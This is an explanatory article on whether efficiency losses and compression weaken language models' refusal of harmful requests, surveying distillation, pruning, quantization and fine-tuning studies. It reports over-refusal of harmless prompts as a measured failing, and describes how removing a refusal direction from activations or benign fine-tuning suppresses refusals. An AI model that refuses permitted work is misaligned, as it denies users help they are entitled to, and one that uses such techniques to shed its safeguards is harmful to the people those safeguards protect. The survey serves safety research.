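# How training losses for efficiency affect the safety behaviour of language models

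## What efficiency losses and safety training each ask of a model

A large language model is a neural network that generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. To train the model, developers run text through it, compute a loss (a number that measures how wrong its predictions were) and adjust the parameters to reduce the loss. Large models are expensive to run, so developers often add terms to the loss that push the network towards lower running costs. They also train it to behave as intended, which includes refusing requests for help with serious harm. Both kinds of training can change the same parameters, so training for efficiency may disrupt the refusals.

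### A loss with several parts

An auxiliary loss is a term that developers add to the main training loss to secure a side goal, such as lower running cost. The total has the form

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{main}}(\theta) + \lambda_1 L_1(\theta) + \lambda_2 L_2(\theta) + \dots$$

where $\theta$ stands for all the parameters. In a language model the main term is usually cross-entropy, which is large when the model gave a low probability to the token that actually came next. Each $L_k$ scores one side goal, and its loss weight $\lambda_k$ sets how much that goal counts. Choosing the weights takes care, because, as Li, Rothermel and colleagues (2026), in *Slicing and Dicing*, point out, the terms change in size at different rates during training. Too small a weight leaves the auxiliary term without effect, and a term that dominates the total can spoil the main task.

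Training lowers the total loss using its gradient, which lists, for each parameter, how fast the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. Each training step moves the parameters slightly against the gradient. The gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, so a single step combines the gradients of all the loss terms, each multiplied by that term's weight.

Now take some safety loss $L_s$, for instance the cross-entropy on a set of model refusals. If $\eta$ is the step size, the auxiliary term's share of one step changes the safety loss by approximately

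$$\Delta L_s \approx -\eta\,\lambda\,(g_s \cdot g_{\text{aux}})$$

Here $g_s$ and $g_{\text{aux}}$ are the gradients of the safety loss and the auxiliary loss, and the dot product multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the results. If the dot product is positive, a step that lowers the auxiliary loss also lowers the safety loss. If it is negative, the same step raises the safety loss, which is called a gradient conflict. The product is zero if no parameter affects both losses, so they can only conflict through shared parameters. The formula covers only one small step, and later steps may undo the harm.

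### Four families of efficiency losses

Load-balancing losses apply to mixture-of-experts models, whose layers contain many subnetworks (experts) and a small network, the router, that sends each token to only a few of them. This design allows a model to have many more parameters without a proportional increase in computation per token. Routers tend to overuse a few experts, which leaves the others poorly trained and overloads some chips while the rest are idle. To counter this, a load-balancing loss pushes the router to use all experts about equally from pretraining onward.

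Distillation trains a student model to match the outputs of a teacher model, which is usually larger. A small student costs less to run than a larger teacher, and often less to train than a small model built from scratch. Developers use distillation during pretraining or fine-tuning, or to restore a model's performance after pruning it.

Pruning-aware training prepares a model for the removal of weights, layers or experts, or repairs it afterwards, so it usually comes late in training. The savings depend on the hardware. *UNICOMP* (von Rad, Cao and Geiger, 2026) reports that zeroing half the weights of Llama-3.1-8B in no regular pattern raised throughput only from 41,498 to 42,337 tokens per second. Zeroing two weights in every group of four, a pattern that the chips can exploit, raised it to 71,194. A half-size model that its developers had pruned and then distilled reached 78,606, but took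 an estimated 140 hours of training, compared with 41 seconds for the pruning alone.

Early-exit losses train a model's intermediate layers to produce usable tokens. Developers apply these losses during pretraining or a later round of training, but the model saves compute only at inference, when it can stop before its last layer.

Load balancing is the clearest example of shared parameters. Its loss updates the router's weights through the same optimisation as the language-modelling loss, as *ID Balancing* (2026) describes. *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026) warns that stronger balancing can hurt the main task when its gradients work against expert specialisation. In practice, balancing seems to do little harm to ordinary quality. Li and colleagues ran more than 2,000 pretraining experiments and found similar quality across a wide range of balancing settings. However,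 their main measure was the average prediction loss on held-out text, which could stay flat while a rare behaviour changed considerably.

### How a model comes to refuse

Pretraining, the longest stage, teaches a model to continue text from a vast corpus, and the resulting base model seldom refuses anything. Refusal comes mostly from post-training, which starts with supervised fine-tuning on example conversations. The loss is still cross-entropy. To teach refusal, developers mix in harmful requests paired with refusals, and *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which a share of about 5% was often enough for safe responses to some 95% of toxic prompts. If $p$ is the refusal share of the training signal, the loss amounts to

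$$L_{\text{SFT}} = (1-p)\,L_{\text{general}} + p\,L_{\text{refusal}}$$

The alignment objective, which is meant to make the model behave as intended, is one term in a weighted sum here, and the data mix acts as its weight. An efficiency loss used during the same stage adds another term.

Developers usually follow this with preference optimisation, which trains the model on pairs of answers to make the better one more likely. Some first train a reward model on such pairs and then train the language model to score highly on it. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), on Nvidia's mixture-of-experts model, describes reward-model data whose rejected answers include both unsafe replies and refusals of safe prompts.

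Once a model refuses reliably, preference training on its own answers can contain few examples that would correct a slow drift away from refusal. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, devoted 10.5% of their fine-tuning signal to refusing harmful requests and 16% to answering harmless requests, many of which closely resembled harmful ones. They then sampled the fine-tuned model's own answers to build 58,272 preference pairs, of which only 5,088 concerned harmful requests. For most harmful prompts, the model never complied, so there was no bad answer to pair with a refusal.

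Ordinary use also rarely triggers the behaviour. There is no good public figure for the share of requests that are harmful, but for a related category, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* reports that about 0.01% of messages show possible signs of a mental-health emergency such as psychosis or mania. If harmful requests were equally rare, failing on every one of them would lower a model's average score on everyday traffic by 0.01 percentage points.

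Researchers have also studied how refusal is represented in a model's activations, the list of numbers that represents each token at each layer. To find a refusal direction, they run harmful and harmless requests through the model, average each group's activations at a fixed layer and position, and subtract the harmless average from the harmful one. The result, scaled to length one, is the refusal direction $r$. Replacing an activation $x$ with $x + \alpha r$, where $\alpha$ is positive, makes the model refuse even harmless requests. Removing the component of $x$ along $r$, by replacing $x$ with $x - (x \cdot r)\,r$, suppresses refusal of harmful requests.

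Arditi and colleagues established this in 2024, and *Minionese* (2026) describes later work that found a more complex structure. One group found cones of directions that can each control refusal. Another separated a direction for harmfulness from the one for refusal, so a model under a jailbreak (a prompt built to get around its refusals) may still represent a request as harmful while answering it. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) computed directions for eleven kinds of non-compliance, including replies to incomplete or impossible requests. The directions differed clearly, with typical cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 (1 would mean identical), yet adding any of them raised refusals of harmful and harmless requests in nearly the same way. A refusal direction is therefore a convenient way to control refusal, but it isn't the whole mechanism.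 Efficiency methods are still a concern, because a change to a small part of the activations can switch refusal off.

### Why one safety number is too few

The unsafe-response rate, which many papers call attack success rate, is the share of harmful requests that a model answers harmfully. The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that it refuses. Both rates matter because a model that refuses every request has an unsafe-response rate of zero but is useless.

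Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (*Beyond Shallow Alignment*, 2026) trained three base models to refuse in three ways: plain fine-tuning, fine-tuning on written reasoning that precedes the safety decision, and a preference method called ORPO. Each cell gives the unsafe-response rate on StrongREJECT, a set of harmful prompts, followed by over-refusal on XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that look harmful.

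| Training | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 65.5% / 6.0% | 72.1% / 0.4% | 33.3% / 17.2% |
| Plain fine-tuning | 34.3% / 59.6% | 31.0% / 36.0% | 7.4% / 62.4% |
| Fine-tuning with reasoning | 6.7% / 42.8% | 7.9% / 0.8% | 4.3% / 24.0% |
| ORPO | 1.2% / 34.4% | 0.0% / 31.6% | 3.8% / 32.0% |

ORPO gave Gemma the lowest unsafe-response rate by a clear margin, but many developers would prefer the version with reasoning once over-refusal is considered, because it refused almost no harmless requests. ORPO also used different prompts, so part of its lead may come from the data. Commercial models show the same tension. In cyber tests of its coding tool, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but over-refused more. Errors are also more common near the boundary between harmful and harmless requests. According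 to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Beam, an open-weight model, refused or redirected 94.7% of clearly harmful requests and complied with 87.7% of clearly harmless ones, but in grey areas these figures fell to 83.4% and 70.8%.

Damaged models can also score well on both safety measures. Neuwinger and colleagues recorded 0% unsafe responses and 0% over-refusal on XSTest for the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, which has no safety training. These scores mean little because the judge could score fewer than half of the model's replies. A model that rambles because of compression could get a low unsafe-response rate in much the same way, so evaluations should include a test of general ability alongside the two safety measures.

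Measured over-refusal also depends on the test. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) found over-refusal of 0.4 to 2.8% on XSTest among the models it examined, against 15.2 to 45.2% on the newer FalseReject. XSTest still separates small research models, as the table shows, but it may miss a real change in a polished commercial model. The same paper notes that a published refusal rate can combine the model's own refusals with those of filters around it. For Claude Opus 5, the provider's classifier blocked 18.6% of the prompts in one harmful set. Training losses change the model but do not change these filters, so a study of losses has to test the model without the filters.

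### Training losses, compression and skipped computation

Writers on efficiency often conflate three interventions. A training loss shapes the parameters while the model learns. Compression alters a finished model by deleting weights or storing them with less numerical precision (quantization). Skipping computation keeps every parameter but uses fewer of them for some tokens when the model is in use. Early exit is one example. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (Li, 2026) describes another, zero-computation experts, which pass a token through unchanged so that easy tokens need less computation.

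Experiments that compress a model or skip some of its computation show which parts of the network refusal depends on. They don't test the effect of an auxiliary loss, which in the strict sense must be a training loss. If a model stops refusing after someone deletes an expert, refusal depended on that expert, but the loss that balanced the experts during training did not necessarily do any harm. Testing for that harm would require training the same model on the same data with and without the loss, then comparing both safety measures.

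Developers commonly prune a model and then repair it by distilling the original model into what remains. If the repaired model refuses less often, the cause could be the missing weights, the distillation loss, or the text used for distillation. The order of the stages also matters. A repair stage after safety training can directly erase refusals the model has learned. A load-balancing loss that acts only in pretraining cannot do this because the model has not yet learned to refuse, though it may affect how well the model learns to do so later.

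A compressed model's accuracy on ordinary benchmarks does not show whether it still refuses harmful requests. Across 17 pairings of a compression method with a model, von Rad and colleagues found practically no rank correlation between retained performance and retained safety (−0.04). Seventeen pairings are too few to rule out a moderate link, and their safety score averages resistance to jailbreaks, refusal of misuse and avoidance of over-refusal, so opposite changes can cancel out.

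Some researchers believe that efficiency losses compete with alignment. In their view, these losses change shared parameters throughout training, and a behaviour that few inputs require can weaken without affecting the averages that developers monitor. Others believe that the losses themselves have little effect and that the damage comes from changes made alongside them, such as deleting weights, skipping layers or using training data without refusals.

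## The view that efficiency losses work against safety

One argument for this view is that efficiency losses give no extra weight to refusing harmful requests. A distillation loss averages the student's errors over all the text in its training set. A load-balancing loss depends on how many tokens each expert receives and has no term for what the model replies. Nothing in these losses therefore prevents training from making refusal a little less reliable if that lowers the total loss.

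### Why an average can hide a rare failure

Suppose that a developer distils a large model into a small one, and that one prompt in 10,000 is harmful. Losses are usually in nats, the unit that natural logarithms produce. Let the student's average error be 0.2 nats on ordinary prompts and 3 nats on harmful ones. An error of 3 nats is severe: if the teacher is certain to refuse, the student gives refusal a probability of only about 5%. The average loss is

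$$\bar L = 0.9999 \times 0.2 + 0.0001 \times 3 \approx 0.2000 + 0.0003$$

The harmful prompts add only 0.0003 nats. Cutting the ordinary error by 0.15%, from 0.2 to 0.1997, saves the same amount, so a student that improves on ordinary prompts by more than this can almost stop refusing and still have a lower loss. These numbers are illustrative, and the real imbalance could be larger. Refusal depends mostly on the first few tokens of a reply, according to earlier work cited in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026). If the student errs by 3 nats on each of the first five tokens of a 100-token refusal and matches the teacher on the rest, its average error on that reply is 0.15 nats, and the harmful prompts add just 0.000015 nats to the total.

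Developers can make this worse by choosing loss weights and training recipes largely by average loss or benchmark accuracy. If the run that scores best happens to refuse less often, they will choose it without noticing the difference.

Developers can also add harmful prompts to the training data, since the loss depends on their share there, not in real traffic. At a share of 5%, which earlier experiments often found sufficient for teaching refusal, an error of 3 nats on harmful prompts would add 0.15 nats to the average loss, close to the 0.19 from all the ordinary prompts combined. The argument also assumes that ordinary answers improve at the expense of refusals, which depends on how the two objectives interact inside the model. If one change to the parameters improves both, training will improve both, though refusals will contribute little to the gradient.

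### Conflict, silence and limited capacity

An efficiency loss can do harm most directly through gradient conflict, in which each small step that reduces the loss makes refusal worse. *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (2020) measures conflict by the cosine similarity of the two losses' gradients, which is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. The gradients conflict when this value is negative.

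*SafeGrad* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared the gradient of a user's fine-tuning task with that of a safety loss. The cosine similarity between the two gradients was 0.02 when the user's data was harmless, −0.05 when a quarter of it was harmful and −0.16 when all of it was. This shows that the gradients can conflict, but here the conflict came from harmful examples in ordinary fine-tuning. An efficiency loss adds no harmful examples, so there is less reason to expect its gradient to oppose refusal.

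A weaker mechanism is that the efficiency loss has no term that depends on refusal, so it neither penalises refusal nor restores it when something else damages it. *What Breaks and What Comes Back* (2026) tested small language models that lost some of their layers and then went through recovery training. Removing layers cut refusal of unsafe prompts from 66–97% to 29–51%, depending on the model family. The original Qwen model had refused 97% of unsafe prompts and 51% of harmless ones. Recovery training on a mixture with safety examples brought both rates back, while a mixture without them produced a model that refused 50% of unsafe prompts and 6% of harmless ones. The damage to refusal of unsafe prompts could therefore remain without training that opposed refusal. However, the second mixture also led to far less over-refusal, so the first wasn't clearly better.

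Refusal could also get too little of a model's limited capacity if other uses of that capacity lower the loss more. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) models a fully trained network as a learner that lowers its test loss as far as its capacity allows, favouring the knowledge that lowers the loss most per unit of capacity. Knowledge from a data source becomes worth storing only once the source's share of the data, or the size of the model, passes a threshold. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) similarly finds that toy models give no capacity to features that matter too little to the loss.

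On this account, a small student model may stop refusing because using that capacity for other tasks reduces the training loss more. It is unclear how well this explanation holds, because adding a single direction to a model's activations can make it refuse, which suggests that refusing takes little capacity. Recognising an unusual harmful request probably takes more, because it requires knowledge of the subject, so capacity limits might weaken refusals of obscure harmful requests well before obvious ones.

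### What compressed image classifiers forget

The best-known evidence that compression harms a minority of cases comes from image recognition. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) trained 30 networks from scratch at each of several levels of pruning, removing weights during training. They compared these networks with 30 unpruned ones and tested whether accuracy on each class had changed by more or less than the overall average. On ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, removing half the weights lowered overall accuracy only from 76.68% to 75.87%, but the change in accuracy on 170 classes differed significantly from the average. Removing 90% lowered overall accuracy to 72.60% and raised the number of such classes to 637.

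Some of these 170 classes would have passed the test by chance. At the 5% significance threshold, about 50 of 1,000 classes should pass that way, and 58 passed when the weights were stored in 16 bits, which barely alters them. But 170 is far above both figures. Some classes gained relative to the average, but the typical loss was much larger than the typical gain.

At 90% pruning, the networks' most common prediction changed for 10.27% of the ImageNet test images. These images were already difficult for unpruned networks, which classified 39.81% of them correctly, against 76.75% of the whole test set. The team also asked 85 people to describe 1,230 images. The participants judged the official label wrong or inadequate for 20.05% of the affected images and 8.90% of the others. A fine distinction between similar classes was needed for 43.55% of the affected images, against 8.9% of the others.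 The affected images were often ambiguous or mislabelled, which is different from being rare.

In a follow-up study of under-represented groups, *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020) trained networks to detect blond hair in photographs of celebrities. Blond men made up 0.85% of the training images, and other blond people 14%. After the team removed 95% of the weights, overall accuracy fell from 94.73% to 93.39%. The relative increase in the false-positive rate was 49.54% for men and 6.32% for everyone else.

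This result supports the rarity argument less than it first appears to. A false positive here is a man without blond hair whom the network labels as blond, and men without blond hair are common in the data. The false positive rate also rose only from 0.93% to about 1.4%. Blond men are the rare group, and the rate at which the networks missed them rose by 8.41%, compared with 40.30% for other blond people. The increase was smaller partly because the unpruned networks already missed 62.65% of blond men, which left less room for the rate to rise. The study shows that a stable average can hide uneven damage across groups, but rarity alone doesn't predict which groups are damaged most.

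### Flipped answers in language models

A language model's total accuracy can also hide changes in individual answers, because gains and losses cancel. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) counted the answers that changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right after compression. Under six quantization schemes, accuracy moved by at most about 2%, while up to 13.6% of answers changed in this way.

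Their explanation uses the margin, the gap in probability between a model's best and second-best answers. Quantization acts much like adding noise to the probabilities, so it mostly changes answers with small margins. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 had an average margin of 0.758 on questions it got right and 0.434 on those it got wrong. One 4-bit scheme accordingly changed 5.0% of its right answers and 13.2% of its wrong ones. There were fewer wrong answers, but they changed more easily, and enough of them became correct to keep the total score steady.

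A model's refusals can also change while its overall refusal rate stays nearly the same. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) tests models that store their intermediate results for earlier tokens at low precision. With 4-bit storage, Mistral-7B's refusal rate on 320 harmful prompts fell only from 35.6% to 33.4%, but 20.2% of the original refusals turned into compliance. The model lost about 23 refusals and gained about 16 new ones, so a developer who checked only the refusal rate would have missed most of the changes.

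Some refusals are more vulnerable to compression than others. In *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026) studied 50 quantized models and found that up to 21% of responses flipped between biased and unbiased with no significant change in the aggregate score. On a test where the models declined to pick an answer with near certainty, fewer than 1% of responses changed. A rarely used refusal could therefore survive compression if the model gives it a much higher probability than any other response.

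Rarity does seem to matter for factual knowledge. Wang and Bagci (2026), in *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression*, damaged eight models in seven ways and counted how often each fact appeared in a large training corpus. Among capital cities that the intact models knew, more frequent facts survived longer, with a median correlation of 0.42. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*, had tested three models under eleven compression methods and reported nearly the opposite. The models lost a larger share of their original accuracy on questions about popular subjects than on questions about obscure ones.

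Wang and Bagci offer a plausible way to reconcile these results. Wu and colleagues grouped questions by the popularity of the subject, but the frequency of the answer is what predicts whether a fact survives. In questions about capitals, the country's frequency had no consistent effect once Wang and Bagci held the capital's frequency constant. Wu and colleagues also did not limit the comparison to facts that the original model knew. Neither team tested refusal, but the pattern would be mildly reassuring if it carries over, because harmful requests are rare and varied while the reply they call for is usually a stock phrase that safety training has repeated thousands of times.

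### Does the loss push against refusal?

Rarity explains why damage goes unnoticed, but it does not by itself show that the efficiency loss caused the damage. *What the Loss Curve Misses* (Lu and Zhang, 2026) shows how models can learn rare knowledge less well even when nothing in training works against it. Lu and Zhang trained small transformers from scratch on invented biographies that appeared between 1 and 256 times, using either 16-bit arithmetic or emulated 4-bit arithmetic, which requires fewer computing resources on suitable chips. The 4-bit models needed 1.32 times as many exposures to recall the same facts, though their validation loss was only about 0.5% higher. When the biographies were part of a larger body of web text, the figures were 1.52 times and 2%.

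Their mathematics makes the rarity argument exact. Let $q(x)$ be the share of facts that appear $2^x$ times, $\mathcal{L}(x)$ the loss on such a fact, and $\delta$ a delay, so that the cheaper model needs $2^\delta$ times as many exposures. The increase in average loss on these facts is

$$\Delta\mathcal{L} = \frac{\sum_x q(x)\,2^x\,[\mathcal{L}(x-\delta)-\mathcal{L}(x)]}{\sum_x q(x)\,2^x}$$

The factor $2^x$ gives frequent facts most of the weight. In the experiment, the most frequent of nine equal groups supplied half of the relevant tokens. If the model has already learned those facts, the bracketed term is close to zero for them, and the delay in learning the rest barely changes the average.

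Lu and Zhang then added zero-mean random noise to the gradients of the 16-bit models. This reproduced the degradation caused by using 4-bit arithmetic in the backward pass, the part of training that computes gradients. Such noise favours no direction, but it shrinks the optimiser's steps and obscures part of the signal. Full 4-bit training also biases the gradients, so noise explains only part of its degradation. Still, a model can learn a rare behaviour more slowly even when nothing in training opposes it.

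A systematic push against refusal should lower it across most models. Studies of finished models that someone has then compressed mostly find changes in both directions:

- Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, examined 802 compressed or perturbed copies of 19 models. Where the model's next-token choice was fragile, compression reduced the margin in about half the cases (a median of 50.4%) and increased it in the other half.
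- Kaya found that 4-bit rounding made one small chat model more likely to continue a harmful reply and another less likely to comply with jailbreak prompts. Random errors of the same size had effects that averaged close to zero, so each shift depended on the particular rounding error.
- *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) reports that over-refusal rose by 22.4 points in one 4-bit Qwen model and fell by 15.2 in another, while the rate across all models went only from 18.6% to 19.1%.

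There are exceptions. When Rath and Maliakkal (2026) pruned Mistral-7B by half in *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias*, the model's reliance on stereotypes rose by 83.7%, while its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose by 3.5%. Still, most of this evidence looks more like random disturbance than a consistent push against safety. It can't settle whether the same is true of training losses, because rounding disturbs a model once, while an auxiliary loss acts at every training step. Even a slight bias against refusal could add up over thousands of steps.

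Measuring gradients does not settle whether efficiency losses work against safety either. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned aligned models on 100 harmless examples and saw unsafe-response rates rise from near zero to as much as 85.7%. They compared examples whose gradients conflicted strongly with safety, examples whose gradients conflicted little, and a random selection. All three sets damaged refusal to a similar degree, so they concluded that gradient conflict is sufficient for the damage but not necessary.

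Comparing gradients can miss damage to safety, perhaps partly because a model that refuses reliably is already close to the minimum of its safety loss. The safety gradient there is almost zero, and so is its dot product with any other gradient. The damage then depends on curvature, which is how steeply the loss rises as the parameters move away from the minimum. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) argues that fine-tuning which starts at right angles to the safety-sensitive directions can still bend into them later. Comparing gradients can also suggest damage that isn't there. *Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale* (2023) reports that gradient conflict does not correlate well with the final performance of models trained on several tasks. A negative cosine between the gradients is a reason to look for damage, but confirming it requires testing the trained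 model.

### What the view predicts

If efficiency losses work against safety, then in a controlled comparison, models trained with a heavier weight on the loss should answer more harmful requests, even when their quality on ordinary requests is the same. The effect should also have the same direction across random seeds and model families. If refusal rises in some and falls in others, noise is the better explanation. Refusals of harmless requests can help identify the cause. A model that has only become more compliant will refuse fewer of them, whereas one that has lost the ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones may answer more harmful requests and refuse more harmless ones.

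Testing which remedies work would reveal the mechanism. If the efficiency and safety gradients conflict, refusal should keep eroding for as long as the efficiency loss is active, unless the training data contains enough refusals to outweigh it. If the training simply doesn't cover refusal, adding a small share of refusals should restore the behaviour with almost no downside, and the weight of the efficiency loss should matter little. If capacity is the limit, refusal should erode less in a larger student model, and restoring it in a small one should make that model worse at something else.

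## The view that the losses are mostly not to blame

People who doubt that efficiency losses compete with alignment point out that refusal can weaken during training that includes no efficiency loss. Distillation and pruning usually involve further training, a smaller network or both, and in their view either change would damage refusal whatever loss the developer used. Some also argue that a loss that trains a student to copy a well-aligned teacher should protect refusal, provided some of the training prompts call for it.

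### Forgetting without an efficiency loss

In the original experiments, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, 2023) fine-tuned two chat models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat, for one pass over Alpaca or Dolly, two collections of harmless everyday instructions with helpful answers. Before and after fine-tuning, they gave each model 330 harmful instructions from 11 categories, and GPT-4 scored every reply for harm from 1 to 5. The share of replies with the worst score rose after fine-tuning.

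| Model | Alpaca | Dolly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 5.5% → 31.8% | 4.5% → 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | 0.3% → 16.1% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

Larger learning rates and smaller batches generally made the damage worse. Qi and colleagues suggested that the model might forget its safety training, or that learning to be more helpful might make it less cautious, but they tested neither explanation.

Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, tested for forgetting in 138 fine-tuned versions of eight newer chat models. For each original model, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that uses the model's activations to separate harmful requests from harmless ones, then applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. In 84 of the 138, compliance with harmful requests had risen by at least 10 percentage points.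 Yet at the last token of the request, the probe separated the two kinds of request about as well in every fine-tuned version as in the original model, including in one version that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests.

The change appeared slightly later, at the last token before the reply begins. Versions with weakened refusal kept a median of 38% of the original separation there, compared with 87% in the others. Compliance had risen more in versions that kept less separation (rank correlation −0.87). A probe shows what information the activations contain, but the model may not use that information. At the request, the weakened versions also kept less of the separation on prompts from unfamiliar sources (84%). Still, it is hard to say that these models have forgotten which requests are harmful.

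The type of data also mattered. On the seven main models, training on Alpaca weakened refusal in all 21 runs that trained only small add-on weights, and compliance rose by a median of 22 points. Maths problems and medical exam questions mostly left refusal intact. Perhaps a model learns from general instruction data to start every reply by helping, but doesn't learn this from exam questions. That would be closer to the second cause Qi and colleagues suggested than to forgetting in the usual sense.

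Guo and colleagues, whose 100 harmless examples had made aligned models unsafe, also argue that the knowledge survives. Ten safety examples brought the unsafe-response rate back to 0%, and 50 were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000 harmless examples. For one model, starting the reply with an apology cut the rate from 59.6% to 2.1%, though an apology would probably make the model decline harmless requests too. Copying final-layer activations from the aligned model into the damaged one restored 96.9% of its preference for refusing. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the final layer feeds almost directly into the choice of the next token, so copying its activations should restore refusal wherever in the network the damage arose.

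Another explanation is that safety training is lost because refusals use stock wording. Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, found that half of Llama-3-8B's replies to harmful prompts began with "I cannot provide information", while the most common opening for harmless prompts appeared in about 1% of replies. Models learned to give a fixed refusal or a fixed, unrelated sentence within about 100 training steps. Stock refusals are therefore easy to learn, but they also seem easy to overwrite. After safety training with stock refusals, Mistral-7B gave harmful replies to 23.9% of prompts, and further fine-tuning on harmless data raised this to 86.5%. With refusals written for each request, the figures were 10.5% and 70.1%. Tailored refusals helped, but most of the protection still disappeared, so stock wording can't be the main cause.

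Distilling an aligned model, or repairing it after pruning, also involves further training, often on harmless text. Refusals will therefore probably weaken somewhat, even if the efficiency loss itself has no effect on them. This argument doesn't apply to load balancing used only in pretraining.

### A smaller model does many things worse

Removing part of a network harms many abilities, and refusal may simply be one of them. In *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, four small models that had lost some of their layers kept at most 7% of their original scores in maths and in function calling (producing correctly formatted calls to software tools). Refusal held up better, as the models kept 29–64%, after correction for chance, of a score that combines refusing unsafe prompts with answering harmless ones. This pattern does not suggest that pruning harms refusal in particular.

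But the pruned models still had enough capacity to refuse and mostly needed training to do so. After training on a million tokens divided equally among six kinds of data, including safety examples, their combined refusal score returned to 96–104% of its original level, even though the removed layers had not been restored. Maths performance reached only 15–38% of its original level.

Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues (2026), in *Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models*, cut computation without changing any weights. Their models apply the same block of weights several times, and a user can choose fewer repetitions. When one model ran two loops instead of four, its accuracy on maths problems fell from 77.5% to 69.2%, while the share of harmful requests it helped with rose from 3.8% to 20.5%. Refusal can evidently be more fragile than general ability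 even without further training, so a refusal rate that falls faster than accuracy does not prove that an efficiency loss trained the model to refuse less. The comparison with maths is uncertain, however, because at a single loop refusal had clearly fallen further than maths in only one of the three models tested.

Size alone doesn't seem to determine how often a model refuses. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) compared 21 open-weight models and found that models of different sizes within a family had similar tendencies to refuse or comply, which they attribute to post-training. This is only indirect evidence, because a small model that went through full safety training is different from a large model that lost half its weights afterwards. Losing capacity also doesn't always make a model less safe, since some pruned models refuse more often and some mixture-of-experts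 models become safer with fewer experts.

Lost capacity can also hide a drop in refusals. *On the Efficiency-Safety Dilemma in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) separated the safe outcomes of compressed reasoning models into refusals and failed attempts to comply. Compression rarely increased refusals. When it reduced the memory that stores earlier tokens, refusals fell and failed attempts rose sharply. The unsafe-response rate can therefore fall even when the model refuses less often, because failed attempts count as safe.

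### When copying a teacher protects refusal

The compatibility argument applies to distillation and to other losses that reward similarity to an aligned model. Let $p$ be the share of harmful prompts in the training data, and let $D$ measure how far the student's output probabilities are from the teacher's. The distillation loss is then

$$L_{\text{distil}} = (1-p)\,D_{\text{harmless}} + p\,D_{\text{harmful}}$$

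Each $D$ is zero when the student matches the teacher. If the student is large enough to match the teacher on all prompts, the same parameters minimise both terms, and there is no lasting conflict between efficiency and refusal. A student too small to do this has to accept a higher value of one term to lower the other. With $p = 0$ the second term vanishes, and the student's behaviour on harmful requests depends on how training on harmless ones generalises.

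Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) provide the clearest support in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*. They fine-tuned two chat models on three harmless tasks in sequence: writing code, summarising German text and answering science questions. They added 350 harmful prompts with refusals and 150 harmless prompts with helpful answers to the 5,000 examples for each task. One version of the training penalised differences between the model's outputs and the original model's on these 500 added examples. Plain fine-tuning raised Llama-3-8B's unsafe-response rate from 5.8% to 38.3%, averaged over three task orders. With the penalty, the average rate was 4.9%.

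The penalty also preserved the original models' faults. Llama-3-8B had refused 72.4% of the harmless prompts in a difficult over-refusal test, and the version trained with the penalty refused 74.9%. Mistral-7B had answered 52.1% of harmful requests before fine-tuning, and it still answered 46.7% after fine-tuning with the penalty. The experiment also provides little evidence about capacity, because the trained model was the same size as the model it copied.

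Copying a safe teacher doesn't always make a student safer, even on data chosen for safety. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) trained students on answers from OpenAI's o1-mini, for which the paper lists a jailbreak success rate of 3.1%, and the students became less safe. The paper suggests that distillation amplified the teacher's small weaknesses and made the students forget some of their own safety training. A student trained on written answers also gets less information than one that matches the teacher's full probabilities. *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that repeated self-distillation, in which the model is its own teacher, can weaken safety training even when the data are harmless.

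### Controls that would separate the explanations

The most direct control is to train on the same data for the same number of steps without the efficiency loss. For distillation, this means training on the same text with ordinary cross-entropy. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado show how strict such controls need to be. In one control, they kept the 500 added examples in the batches but excluded them from the loss, so that batching and the number of updates stayed the same. The average unsafe-response rate differed by up to 3.3 points from that of ordinary fine-tuning, even though neither version learned from the added examples.

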